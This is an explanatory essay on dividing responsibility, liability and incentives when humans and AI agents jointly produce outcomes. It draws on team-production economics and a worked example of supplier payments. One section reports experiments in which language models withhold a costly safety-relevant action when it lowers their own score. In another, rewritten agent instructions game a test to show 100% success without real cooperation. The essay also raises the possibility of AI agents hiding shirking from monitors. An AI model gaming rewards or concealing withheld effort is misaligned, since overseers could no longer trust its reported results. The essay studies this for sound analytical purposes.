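# Attributing responsibility for outcomes jointly produced by humans and AI agents

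## What it means to be responsible for a joint result

Attributing responsibility for a joint outcome means working out who contributed to it, how much each party contributed, and who should answer for it, pay for it or take the credit. Courts, employers and accident investigators have long done this for teams of people. Some teams now include AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps and take actions themselves. For example, an agent may write code that an engineer approves, or draft a diagnosis that a doctor signs. If the code fails or the diagnosis is wrong, an outsider often sees only the result and has to guess how it was produced.

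### Team production

Economists met the same difficulty long before AI agents existed. *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) bases its explanation of why firms exist on the difficulty of measuring each worker's contribution. A farmer who grows 10% more wheat takes in 10% more money at the going price, so the market measures the farmer's work and pays for it in one step. But when two men lift heavy cargo into trucks together, somebody who knows only the total weight loaded that day cannot work out how much either man added.

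Alchian and Demsetz thought each man's contribution to team production was hard to define as well as hard to measure. If two men's efforts, X₁ and X₂, produce output Z = aX₁² + bX₂², the first term is one man's contribution and the second is the other's. In team production, the output can't be split this way. The cross-partial derivative, ∂²Z/∂X₁∂X₂, measures how the extra output from a little more effort by one man changes as the other man's effort changes. The output is a sum of separate parts if this derivative is zero; otherwise, one man's contribution can't be defined without specifying the other's effort. For example, when two men lift a crate too heavy for either alone, neither man's lift would move it without the other's. Alchian and Demsetz's definition of team production also requires several types of resource. When those resources don't all belong to one person, the owners' interests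 can diverge, which creates the organisational problem.

This leads to shirking. If the men could watch each other without effort, neither could make the other bear part of the loss from his slacking. Because watching takes effort, a man who eases off keeps all of the rest he gains and bears only part of the lost output. His behaviour offers clues, such as how fast he moves to the next piece, how many cigarette breaks he takes, and whether the load tilts down towards his side, but somebody has to take the time to look. Alchian and Demsetz mention university staff who use office telephones and paper for private purposes. Administrators could identify each culprit but choose not to, because the search would cost more than the misuse. Even a perfectly sensible organisation will therefore leave some conduct unattributed. Alchian and Demsetz's remedy for shirking was a specialist monitor, who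 has a reason to stay alert because he keeps whatever the team earns after paying everyone else.

### A wrong payment of $100,000

Suppose a firm's AI agent prepares payments to suppliers, and a clerk approves each one before the money leaves. The agent gets 2% of payments wrong. A careful check takes the clerk effort worth $0.90 and catches 90% of the errors. One day the clerk approves a payment without checking it, and $100,000 goes out in error.

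Three parties are involved besides the agent. The developer built it. The firm is both the deployer, which puts the agent to work, and the principal, which wants the work done and sets the rewards and penalties. The clerk is the reviewer. Real cases tend to involve more parties. The Law Commission (2025), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, counted seven steps in its discussion paper *AI and the Law*, from collecting training data through fine-tuning and testing to monitoring after release. A different company may handle each step, possibly in a different country.

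The payments case is team production in the strict sense. Over 1,000 payments, the agent prepares about 20 wrong ones. A clerk who checks everything stops 18 of them, and a clerk who checks nothing stops none. If the developer halves the agent's error rate to 1%, the same careful clerk stops only 9 errors while working just as hard. The effect of the developer's improvement also depends on how much the clerk checks. It keeps 10 wrong payments from going out if the clerk checks nothing, but only one if the clerk checks everything. The share of payments that go out wrong is r(1 − 0.9c), where r is the agent's error rate and c is the share of payments that the clerk checks, and this product cannot be rewritten as a sum of separate contributions from the developer and the clerk.

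So an auditor who knows only that 10 of 1,000 payments went out wrong cannot tell whether the agent has a 1% error rate and the clerk checks nothing, or the agent has a 2% error rate and the clerk checks about 56% of the payments. A single correct payment is even less informative, since an agent with a 2% error rate gets 98% of payments right before anyone checks them.

When one cargo loader slacks, the other's effort becomes less productive, but in the payments case a better agent is worth more the less the clerk checks. A firm can therefore easily buy a better agent and not notice that the checking has stopped.

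The clerk, however, faces the same temptation as the loader. A careful check of a $100,000 payment has a 1.8% chance of stopping an error (a 2% chance that there is one, times a 90% chance of catching it). The check therefore saves the firm $1,800 on average, if the firm would otherwise lose the whole sum, but the clerk bears its $0.90 cost. Unless something ties the clerk's interests to the firm's, skipping the check is the comfortable choice, since 98% of payments have no error to catch.

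### Five things "responsible" can mean

"The clerk was responsible for the lost $100,000" could mean several things. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) traces the effort to sort these meanings to the 1960s, when the philosophers of law H.L.A. Hart and Joel Feinberg independently catalogued the senses of the word. For AI, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses four senses adapted from Hart: causal, role, legal and moral. For joint work between people and agents, it helps to treat credit as a separate, fifth sense.

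The most basic sense of responsibility is having *caused* the outcome. For Porter and colleagues, a party needs only to be a cause, not necessarily the only or main one. The agent's wrong entry caused the loss. The clerk's skipped check very probably did too, since a careful check would have caught the error nine times in ten.

*Blame* is moral fault, and it requires more than causing something. According to Porter and colleagues, the person must also have been able to choose otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care. A clerk whose firm allowed three seconds per payment caused as much as a clerk who was watching football, but most people would blame them very differently.

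*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm, though lawyers also use the word for exposure to criminal punishment. In negligence, the basis of many civil claims in common-law countries, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Porter and colleagues treat causing the harm as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the law can hold a party vicariously responsible with no causal contribution of its own, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong. Someone still caused the harm in those cases, but it was not the party held liable.

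The *duty to answer* for an outcome comes with a role. Whoever runs the firm's payments department has to explain the loss, deal with the supplier and fix the process, even if they were on holiday when the money was sent. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises it, defines role responsibility in terms of whose duty it was, or is, to do something about the matter. The present tense matters because this duty can exist before anything has gone wrong and can continue after legal proceedings have ended.

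*Credit* is what somebody deserves for a good outcome. People don't assign it the same way they assign blame. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on robot errors, cites evidence that people spread responsibility for good events over a larger group than responsibility for bad ones. This may be because people risk little by praising someone, while a wrongful accusation can seriously harm the accuser.

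Survey respondents distinguish some of these senses. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), an experiment about bail decisions, participants assigned tasks, authority, power and obligation more to humans than to AI systems, but assigned cause, blame, praise and liability to both in similar degree. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants rated the AI higher than the human as a cause, at 73 versus 60 on average, but blamed them about equally, at 65 and 62. I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, since the gaps varied a lot between conditions. But they still cast doubt on the argument that if an outcome was mostly the AI's doing, it was mostly the AI's fault, even as a description of what people think.

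### Settling the past and improving the future

People also want attributions for different purposes, including dividing a past loss fairly and encouraging better conduct in the future. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats both as formal problems: how to allocate responsibility given what the agents did, and how agents will choose their strategies once they know the allocation rule.

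A rule can create a decent incentive for future conduct and still treat past conduct unjustly. Suppose the firm fines the clerk for every wrong payment that gets through. The fine gives the clerk a reason to check. But a clerk who checks all 1,000 payments with full care will still miss about two errors, and will be fined for each despite having done nothing wrong.

Suppose an investigator divides the $100,000 loss equally between the agent and the clerk. This may be a fair description of the past, but it weakens the incentive to prevent future losses, because nobody bears the agent's $50,000 share unless the firm or the developer pays it. Passing that share to a human party doesn't remove the problem either. The economist Bengt Holmström proved that, in team production, no rule that shares out exactly what the team produces can in general give every member the right incentive.

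Trying to settle who was responsible for an outcome can also make it harder to learn from it. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause", because readers associate it so strongly with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overdone, since causing harm is only one condition of being at fault. I think they're right about that, but NHS England may still be right to avoid the word, because a nurse who expects it to lead to a disciplinary hearing will say less.

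### Why the agent cannot carry its own share

An AI agent can be responsible for an outcome in the sense of causing it. It selects the account and the amount, and *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) points out that such systems produce outcomes their developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can also have tasks, but not legal or moral duties, liability or moral responsibility. Their moral argument is that an AI system does not act voluntarily, which some philosophers would dispute. Their legal position is firmer, because the Law Commission states that AI systems have no separate legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one.

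The practical obstacles are also clear. The payments agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay $100,000 or any other sum. It earns no salary, so it loses no income if the firm stops using it. The developer loses money instead. The developer can retrain the agent to make fewer mistakes, and this may work very well, but it compensates nobody.

Even identifying what to punish is hard. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that penalising a whole model would also punish all its "innocent" instances. In a story from *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a household's AI agent spawns seventeen copies to speed up the home internet connection and enlists other companies' models. The FBI arrives three months later because one of the systems used a defence contractor's network, but some of the agents involved no longer exist.

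Arbel and colleagues think the law should reach beyond the humans. They argue that although employers answer for some of what their employees do, a legal system that could never hold employees liable would work badly, because employees often know things their employers can't find out. They propose a legal entity, owned by humans and managed by AIs, that could hold property, sign contracts and lose its assets in court. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a more modest proposal, which would require certain agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do. It is modelled on the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that capped an owner's liability. The Law Commission notes that legal personality for AI could close gaps in liability, among other advantages, but that developers might use it to shield themselves from liability.

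These proposals aim both to compensate victims and to improve the agent's conduct, but a fund could do the first without the second. It can compensate a victim whatever the agent's internal workings. It will improve the agent's conduct only if the agent pursues goals that money helps it achieve and takes the threat of losing money into account, which depends on the particular system. For now, the pressure has to be applied to people and companies. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, for example, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

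### The order of the work

Whether an attribution succeeds depends mostly on what happens before the loss. The firm first designs the arrangement by deciding what the clerk and the developer stand to gain or lose, and how anyone will find out whether the clerk is really checking. It then has to keep records, since a bare approval looks the same whether the clerk spent two minutes on the payment or none. An investigator can use those records to test causes by asking what would have happened if the clerk had checked, or if the agent had been more accurate. Dividing the loss into shares comes next, because each share depends on what that party's conduct changed. The next step is to judge who is to blame, who pays and, when the outcome is good, who gets the credit. The last step is evaluation, which means finding out whether fewer wrong payments go out than before.

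## Setting rewards and penalties when only the joint result is visible

A firm that sees only the joint result can reward and punish people only for that result. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that sharing out the proceeds gives people too little reason to work, even though everyone gains when the team does well. The remedy is an outsider who can withhold money from the whole team.

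### Holmström's theorem

Suppose two people choose efforts a₁ and a₂, which nobody else can observe. Their output is x = a₁ + a₂, and an effort of a costs the person who makes it a²/2, both measured in money. At effort level a, a small increase in effort adds 1 to output and a to cost per unit of effort, so working harder is worthwhile until a reaches 1. When both people choose this efficient level, output is 2, each person's effort costs 1/2, and the surplus is 1.

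If the two split the output equally, each keeps half of what extra effort adds but bears all of its cost, so each chooses an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1, the efforts cost 1/8 each, and the surplus is 0.75. Each person ends up with 0.375 instead of 0.5, but neither can gain by working harder alone. If they instead get shares s and 1 − s, their efforts are s and 1 − s, and the surplus is 1 − s²/2 − (1 − s)²/2. This is highest when s is 1/2, so any unequal split is worse.

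Output in this example is a simple sum, so each person's contribution is well defined, unlike in Alchian and Demsetz's cargo-loading example. Hidden effort alone is enough to cause the problem.

In the general case, let sᵢ(x) be the pay of member i when the output is x, and let vᵢ(aᵢ) be the cost of that member's effort. Budget balance means that the payments add up to x, whatever x is. Efficient effort requires ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ), so that the last bit of effort adds as much as it costs. But a self-interested member stops where sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ). Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, so every member must receive the whole of each extra dollar. A team of n members would then have to pay out n dollars for each extra dollar it produced, but budget balance allows only one.

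*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth rules, and a rule with sudden jumps might do better. Border's full proof rules out those rules too, and shows why they fail. Suppose output is 1.9 instead of 2. Either person could have caused this by cutting effort from 1 to 0.9, which saves 0.095. Since nobody knows who slacked, the rule can deter both only by cutting each person's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.19 in total, whenever output is 1.9. But output has fallen by only 0.1, and the members must receive all of what remains, so their total pay can fall by only 0.1. In general, for a shortfall of ε below 1, the cuts must total at least 2ε − ε², which is more than ε.

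The theorem assumes that the team's output is a single number. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, an efficient rule that balances the budget generally exists if output has enough separate dimensions. This requires at least three dimensions for two people who each supply one kind of effort, and at least two for three or more people. A firm can therefore benefit from measuring a joint project in several ways, even if no measure isolates one person's contribution.

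### Punishing the whole group

Holmström's solution is to give up budget balance. The firm promises each person 1 if output reaches 2, and nothing if it falls short. Someone whose partner supplies 1 can also supply 1 and net 0.5 after the cost of effort, or supply less and be paid nothing. Efficient effort is now an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own effort. The members still receive the entire output when it reaches 2, but they receive nothing if it falls short by 0.1.

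The same promise supports other equilibria. In one, neither person works, because anyone working alone would have to supply 2 units, at a cost of 2, to earn 1. In others, the group penalty gets the job done, but one person does more of the work. For example, if one person supplies only 0.6, the other's best reply is to supply 1.4, at a cost of 0.98, for a net gain of 0.02.

The bonus also works only if output is predictable. Rasmusen (2005) points out in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* that free riding returns if output depends partly on luck, or if the members don't know exactly where the threshold is. Suppose luck moves output up or down by as much as 1, with every amount equally likely. Two people who each supply 1 now have a 50% chance of the bonus, which only just covers their effort. Someone who cuts back to 0.5 still has a 25% chance and comes out 0.125 ahead. The firm could restore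 full effort by doubling the bonus to 2 each, but it would then owe 4 when output was only between 2 and 3, and would need outside money to pay it.

The payments team's results depend a lot on luck, since even a careful clerk misses about two errors in 1,000 payments. That clerk would earn a bonus for 1,000 payments with no missed errors only about one time in seven.

### Who keeps the forfeited output

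If output is 1.9 and nobody gets paid, someone has to take the 1.9. The members would rather abandon the contract and share the output, and if they expect to do that, the penalty won't deter them. Holmström's solution gives the forfeited output to a principal outside the team, who will enforce the contract. Unlike Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, this principal doesn't have to watch anyone work.

Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that this gives the principal a reason to want the team to fail. In the example, the principal gets nothing if output is 2 and 1.9 if output is 1.9. A member who cuts effort to 0.9 loses 1 in pay and saves 0.095 in effort, so a secret bribe of 0.91 would persuade him. The principal would still be 0.99 ahead, and the other member would have worked for no pay. Members who suspect this have little reason to trust the arrangement.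 Eswaran and Kotwal offer this as the reason firms spend so much on supervision when group penalties would be cheaper. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replied that a suitable payment scheme for the principal can remove the incentive to cheat.

How much the objection matters depends on what the principal loses when the team fails. A firm that withholds a bonus of a few thousand dollars after sending $100,000 to the wrong account has not profited from the mistake. But if its contract with the developer refunds a whole year's fees when the error rate goes even slightly over a limit, the firm might well prefer a small failure to none, and the developer has reason to worry about who counts the errors.

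### Punishing all but one

If team members dislike risk, the money can stay inside the team. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, observed that Holmström's theorem assumes people care only about their average pay. Budget balance limits how far average pay can fall after a shortfall, but not how risky that pay can become.

Four people work as in the earlier example, where efficient output is 4 and each gets 1. Each can afford to lose at most 2. If one of them cuts effort by 0.1, output falls to 3.9. Under Rasmusen's "scapegoat" contract, a lottery picks one person to pay 2, and the other three get about 1.97 each. Under his "massacre" contract, three people pay 2 each and the fourth collects 9.9. Average pay is 0.975 under both contracts, only 0.025 less than before. Someone who cared only about the average would slack, because cutting effort saves 0.095. A cautious person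 would also weigh the risk, which under the massacre contract means giving up a certain 1 for a three-in-four chance of losing 2.

Rasmusen proved that if any budget-balancing contract can produce efficient effort, the massacre contract can, because it creates the riskiest possible lottery. It produces efficient effort when people are sufficiently cautious or have enough to lose. He conceded that random punishment may be morally distressing, but in his model nobody is ever punished, because everyone works and output never falls short. That defence fails when output can fall short even though everyone works. A payments team using this contract would regularly ruin people who had done nothing wrong. The draw also has to happen immediately after a shortfall, because until it does, everyone would rather call it off.

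### When one member is an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent replaces one of the two original people, always adds 1 to output whatever anyone pays, and costs 0.5 to run. Holmström's theorem needs at least two members who choose their effort, and only one is left. The firm can take a fixed 1 and let the human keep the rest, x − 1, so the two payments always add up to the output. The human receives the full return on each extra unit of effort and chooses an effort of 1, which is efficient, so there is no more free riding. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) makes a related case for declaring a single person responsible to solve a free-rider problem.

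This works only if the agent's contribution is fixed. But a developer decides how thoroughly to test the agent, and a deployer decides which jobs to give it and how carefully to set it up. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) notes that delegating work to AI brings in the provider's interests as well as the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent's output equals the developer's hidden effort, which has the same cost of a²/2, and the developer gets a fixed fee. The developer then has no reason to put in any effort. Output falls to 1, all of it from the human, and the surplus is 0.5, less than the 0.75 from an equal split. This is the extreme case, since a developer that wants repeat business has other reasons to do good work.

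Sharing achieves a smaller fraction of the best possible surplus as the number of parties behind the agent grows. With n contributors of this kind, the best possible surplus is n/2, and an equal split yields 1 − 1/(2n). That is 75% of the best possible for two contributors, 56% for three, and 27% for seven contributors (one for each step in the Law Commission's count).

The human may also be too poor to bear the full return. A payments clerk would have to lose $100,000 for every wrong payment. In a 2005 chapter, Rasmusen works through a milder case, in which an executive's hard work costs him 10 and raises the chance of a profit of 400 from 50% to 90%. To make the work worthwhile, his pay must be at least 25 higher when the profit arrives. A contract that fines him 345 for failure and pays him 55 for success would achieve this while leaving him with 5 on average after the cost of his effort,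 the same as his next-best job. But he has no money to pay a fine, so the firm has to offer 0 for failure and 25 for success, which leaves him with 12.5 on average. A firm can still motivate someone with no savings, but it has to pay more on average than it would if that person could cover a fine.

Even a rich clerk might refuse the job, because whoever keeps the full return also bears any losses from the agent's bad luck. Insurance would reduce that risk, but it would also weaken the incentive to be careful. Rasmusen's lotteries use risk aversion to the firm's advantage, so they are unlikely to have much effect on a large developer that can spread its losses over thousands of customers.

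### A chain of workers who watch each other

Coworkers usually see some of each other's effort, even if their employer doesn't. In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025) studied how adding an AI agent to a team affects this mutual observation. In their main example, three workers act in turn. Each sees whether the worker just before did their part, then either works, at a cost of c, or shirks. The firm sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays each worker a set wage if it does. Each extra worker who puts in effort raises the chance of success by more than the last one did.

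The cheapest contract for the firm relies on workers' fear that if they shirk, those after them will too. The firm sets wages just high enough to make working worthwhile for someone whose predecessor worked. If the predecessor shirked, the next worker does better to shirk too, because their own effort has become less useful. If the first worker shirks, everyone after them therefore does the same.

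Suppose the project is sure to succeed if all three work, and each shirker halves its chance of success. If the first worker shirks, the other two do as well, and the chance falls from 1 to 1/8. It falls to 1/4 if the middle worker shirks, because the last then shirks too, and to 1/2 if only the last worker shirks. Each worker's wage has to equal c divided by the fall in the chance of success, so it is 1.14c for the first worker, 1.33c for the middle one and 2c for the last. The last worker earns the most because no later worker would shirk in response.

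Now the firm gets one AI agent, which can take any worker's place. It never shirks, it costs c to run, and the next worker can't tell its work from a human's. Putting the agent in the middle is a mistake, because if the first worker shirks, the agent works anyway, and the last worker sees a finished task and carries on. The first worker's shirking then lowers the chance of success only to 1/2, so the firm has to raise that worker's wage to 2c. The table applies the formulas of Cheng and colleagues to this example, with wages in multiples of c and the firm's average total cost in the last column.

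| Where the AI agent works | First worker | Middle worker | Last worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.14 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.48 |
| Always in the middle | 2.00 | AI | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Always first | AI | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.33 |
| Always last | 1.33 | 2.00 | AI | 4.33 |
| First 45% of the time, last 55% | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.00 | 4.27 |
| Always last, but stops if the middle worker shirked | 1.14 | 1.33 | AI | 3.48 |

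Replacing the middle worker in a team of three with a tireless AI agent makes the team more expensive than using no agent. Cheng and colleagues proved that the best plan for such a team never replaces the middle worker. Their proof assumes that the workers differ only in their position, but Cheng and colleagues accept that a firm might replace a middle worker who was unusually costly or unskilled.

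The best plan assigns the agent at random to first or last place, so the middle worker can't tell whether it has already done its part or has yet to act. Shirking does less damage if the agent has yet to act, so the middle worker's wage depends on how likely that is. The wage rises slowly at first and then faster as the agent goes last more often, which is why mixing the two positions works better than always putting it first or always putting it last.

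The firm should sometimes leave the agent idle. If it always places the agent either first or last, a worker in the first position knows that the agent is last, so at least one member will work whatever that worker does. Write p₀, p₁ and p₃ for the chance of success when none, one or all three members work. Leaving some AI capacity unused is best exactly when p₁² is greater than p₀p₃, which means that the first unit of effort makes a large proportional difference. Suppose the chances with zero, one, two and three members working are 2%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Using the agent constantly raises the first worker's wage from 1.02c to 1.25c, and keeping it off some projects brings that wage back down.

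The random plan saves only 0.06c compared with a fixed one in the main example, and it works only if the workers don't know the agent's position. An investigator would need that information after a failure, so a firm that cares about attribution might reasonably give up the saving. The plan in the table's last row is more attractive. If the agent stops whenever the previous step was not done, workers have just as much reason to fear that shirking will spread, and the firm can put the agent last. Cheng and colleagues describe this as an AI that shirks, but a sensible payments system would also stop at an invoice that nobody had approved.

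### Whether AI agents shirk

In every row but the last, the agent always works. Cheng and colleagues defend this assumption by citing the view that AI doesn't get bored, grow tired or want a corporate jet. That is true, but an agent can withhold effort even if it doesn't want a rest.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a text game based on Holmström's theory. Each of two agents has a case with one unsafe option that only the other agent can uncover. An agent that uncovers it loses k points and gives up a personal reward of 0.35 points. In one experiment, a scripted partner always did its part, so the team won 1 point if the tested agent uncovered its partner's unsafe option and nothing if it didn't. The tested agent received a share α of that point. Uncovering the option was always worthwhile for the team, but it was worthwhile for the agent only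 if α was greater than 0.35 + k.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this boundary almost perfectly. It never paid the fee when doing so would have lowered its net score by 0.05 points, and always paid when doing so would have raised it by 0.05. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched just as sharply, paying in 0 of 405 decisions when it stood to lose points and 404 of 405 when it stood to gain them. Anthropic's models were more willing to pay at their own expense. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46% of the decisions where doing so would have lowered its score, and Fable 5 paid in 98%. Misunderstanding can't explain the difference, since all four models correctly identified the higher-scoring choice at least 99.7% of the time. But Fable 5 didn't cooperate reliably in the full game, where it had no scripted partner. It sought information in 56% of cases when there was no fee and 6% when the fee was 0.15, and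 its team never succeeded.

The finding suggests that an agent scored on its own share of the team's result may behave as Holmström's theory predicts. It doesn't show that these agents are inclined to slack, because they were following an objective the experiment gave them. The problem is also easier to fix with AI agents than with people. Budget balance is a constraint only when the reward is money, so a firm that rewards agents with points can credit each one with the team's entire result. The same is true of the rewards used in training.

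Another of Malenfant's experiments shows that rewarding the joint result can still go wrong. He used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the score in the game. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which the agents paid for information fell from 51% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in this version was always the one that looked most attractive, and the new instructions relied on that pattern. When Malenfant removed the pattern, team success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to zero. Anyone who saw only the 100% success rate would have thought the agents were cooperating perfectly.

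An agent that only appears to have done its part is a bigger problem for Cheng and colleagues' chain than one that openly shirks. Their threat works because the next worker can see that somebody has stopped. If the shirking is hidden, the next worker carries on, and the firm finds out when the project fails. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also raises the possibility that AI agents could cheat in ways people can't detect, and suggests that other AI agents might be better able to monitor them.

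### When AI makes people harder to motivate

An AI agent that never shirks can still make its human partner more likely to shirk. Drawing on studies of writing, customer support and similar jobs, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* that AI makes acceptable work much easier but excellent work only a little easier. In their model, careful work always produces a good result, while minimal work produces one with probability q. Careful work takes more effort, and the firm can pay only for results. To make care worthwhile, the payment for a good result must be at least the money value of the extra effort divided by 1 − q.

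Suppose a good result is worth 22 to the firm. Careful work always produces one, and minimal work does so half the time. Careful work costs the worker 10 and minimal work costs 4, so the firm has to pay 12 for a good result to get careful work. The firm makes a profit of 10, and the worker is left with 2, compared with 1 from the next-best option. AI then lowers the costs of careful and minimal work to 9 and 1. At the old wage, the worker would clear 3 from careful work and an average of 5 from minimal work, and so does minimal work. The firm would have to pay 16 for a good result to get careful work again, which would cut its profit to 6. It does better to accept minimal work at a flat wage of 2, for an average profit of 9. The firm and the worker each end up with 1 less than before, even though AI has made the work easier.

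Fahn and colleagues call the new position a "bad job", with low pay, little discretion and no reward for care. A firm that foresaw this might prefer to keep AI out, but it often can't. They cite a survey in which about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions to language models, while staff at more than 90% used personal AI tools for work. The model's conclusions depend on AI saving more effort on minimal work than on careful work. A tool that mainly made careful work easier, for example by pointing the clerk to the few payments that needed a close look, would have the opposite effect.

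*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if a firm pays reviewers only for the accuracy of the final result, the cost of getting them to review carefully grows without limit as the AI they review improves.

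## Making sure the person who checks the AI is really checking

A firm that cannot see who contributed what can hire a monitor, but the monitor may slack too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed making the monitor the residual claimant, in effect the firm's owner, who loses money when others slack.

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, objected that ownership can also give the monitor a reason not to check. Suppose the owner of a loading firm promises a man $100 if the owner sees him work hard all day. Checking takes effort, and admitting that the man worked hard means paying him $100, so once the crates are on the truck, the owner would rather do neither. A loader who foresees this won't work hard. The argument is strongest for one-off jobs, because a loader who is coming back next week can punish a cheating owner by slacking then. Alchian and Demsetz's answer has a more basic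 problem in the payments example, because a clerk can't afford to own the firm.

### Paying for a report that matches

Rahman gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays a bonus for mismatches, Bob will report one without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the till to know which report will get him paid.

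The general version has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working costs Friday $1 of effort, and checking costs Robinson $1. Robinson learns whether Friday worked only if he checks. The owner secretly gives Friday an instruction, which is to work 90% of the time and to shirk the other 10%. Robinson earns $1.11 (1/0.9) for reporting "worked" when the instruction was to work, and $10 (1/0.1) for reporting "shirked" when it was to shirk. He earns nothing if his report doesn't match the instruction.

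| What Robinson does | Average pay | Cost of effort | What he keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports what he saw | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Always reports "worked" without checking | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Always reports "shirked" without checking | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Learns the instruction from Friday | $2 | $0 | $2 |

Robinson earns no more by guessing than by checking, whichever way he guesses. But these payments leave him indifferent between the two, so a sensible owner would pay a little more. Adding 10% to both payments leaves him with $1.20 if he checks and $1.10 if he guesses.

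Robinson doesn't have to check every day. Suppose the owner asks him to check one day in five, and Friday doesn't know which days. If Friday earns $5 each time he was told to work and Robinson confirms that he did, working brings him $1 on average, which covers his effort.

The owner loses Friday's output on the days he tells Friday to shirk. Telling him to shirk only 1% of the time reduces the loss and keeps Robinson's average pay at $2, but it raises the reward for a correct "shirked" report to $100. Rahman suggests that a harmless instruction, such as to change socks, could replace the instruction to shirk, but Robinson might then check only Friday's socks and not his work.

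The table's last row shows how collusion makes the contract fail. If Friday reveals his instruction, Robinson collects $2 without checking. Friday can also sleep through a day when he should be working while Robinson reports "worked", and the owner pays both men though neither did his job. Rahman found a payment scheme under which Friday gains nothing by volunteering his instruction, but with only two people, no scheme stops Robinson from buying it. Adding a second worker makes collusion-proof incentives possible.

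A worker can also silence a monitor with threats. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a monitor who sees misconduct at no cost but fears retaliation for reporting it. The paper mentions eBay's feedback system, where traders could retaliate against a bad review and 99.1% of the feedback was positive. A payments clerk is in a similar position to the monitor if the manager who chose the AI agent also decides the clerk's promotion.

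Suppose head office investigates 80% of the teams it receives a complaint about and 1% of the others. A manager whose team is investigated can then be almost certain that the clerk complained. If the rates are 60% and 20%, the manager can't be nearly so sure. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore recommend investigating some teams that nobody has complained about, even though this wastes money and bothers innocent people. They advise bringing the two rates close enough together that people start to complain, then raising both in proportion.

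### Why better AI makes checking expensive

In Rahman's model, the owner decides how often Friday shirks. A firm that uses an AI agent usually has to wait for the agent's own mistakes to test its reviewer, and these become rarer as the agent improves. Keeping a human reviewer alert therefore costs more as the AI becomes more reliable, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon called the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025.

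In the payments example, where a $0.90 check catches 90% of errors, suppose the firm pays the clerk R dollars for each payment that turns out to be correct, and nothing for a wrong one. If the agent's error rate is p, checking raises the chance of a correct payment by 0.9p, so the clerk gains 0.9pR on average. This covers the $0.90 only if R is at least 1/p. The firm must pay the clerk at least $50 per correct payment when p is 2%, and at least $1,000 when p is 0.1%, although the check costs $0.90 in both cases.

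A better agent can leave the firm worse off. The firm's cost per payment is the clerk's pay plus the average loss from errors that get through, at $100,000 each. At a 1% error rate, the pay is about $100 and the loss is $100. If the developer cuts the error rate to 0.4%, the loss falls to $40 but the pay rises to $250, so the total rises from about $200 to $290. Below an error rate of about 0.33%, the firm does best to stop checking. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, a rational firm may prefer less reliable AI, or it may rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures. Bastani and Cachon also found that oversight costs less when people can predict where the AI is weak.

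Finance workers can benefit from the same effect. Colliard and Zhao (2025) show in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* that better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises the pay needed to prevent shirking.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* generalises the 1/p result. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and reviewers care only about their average pay, that pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Checking a random sample of the clerk's work doesn't help, because it reduces the clerk's expected reward as well as the firm's effort.

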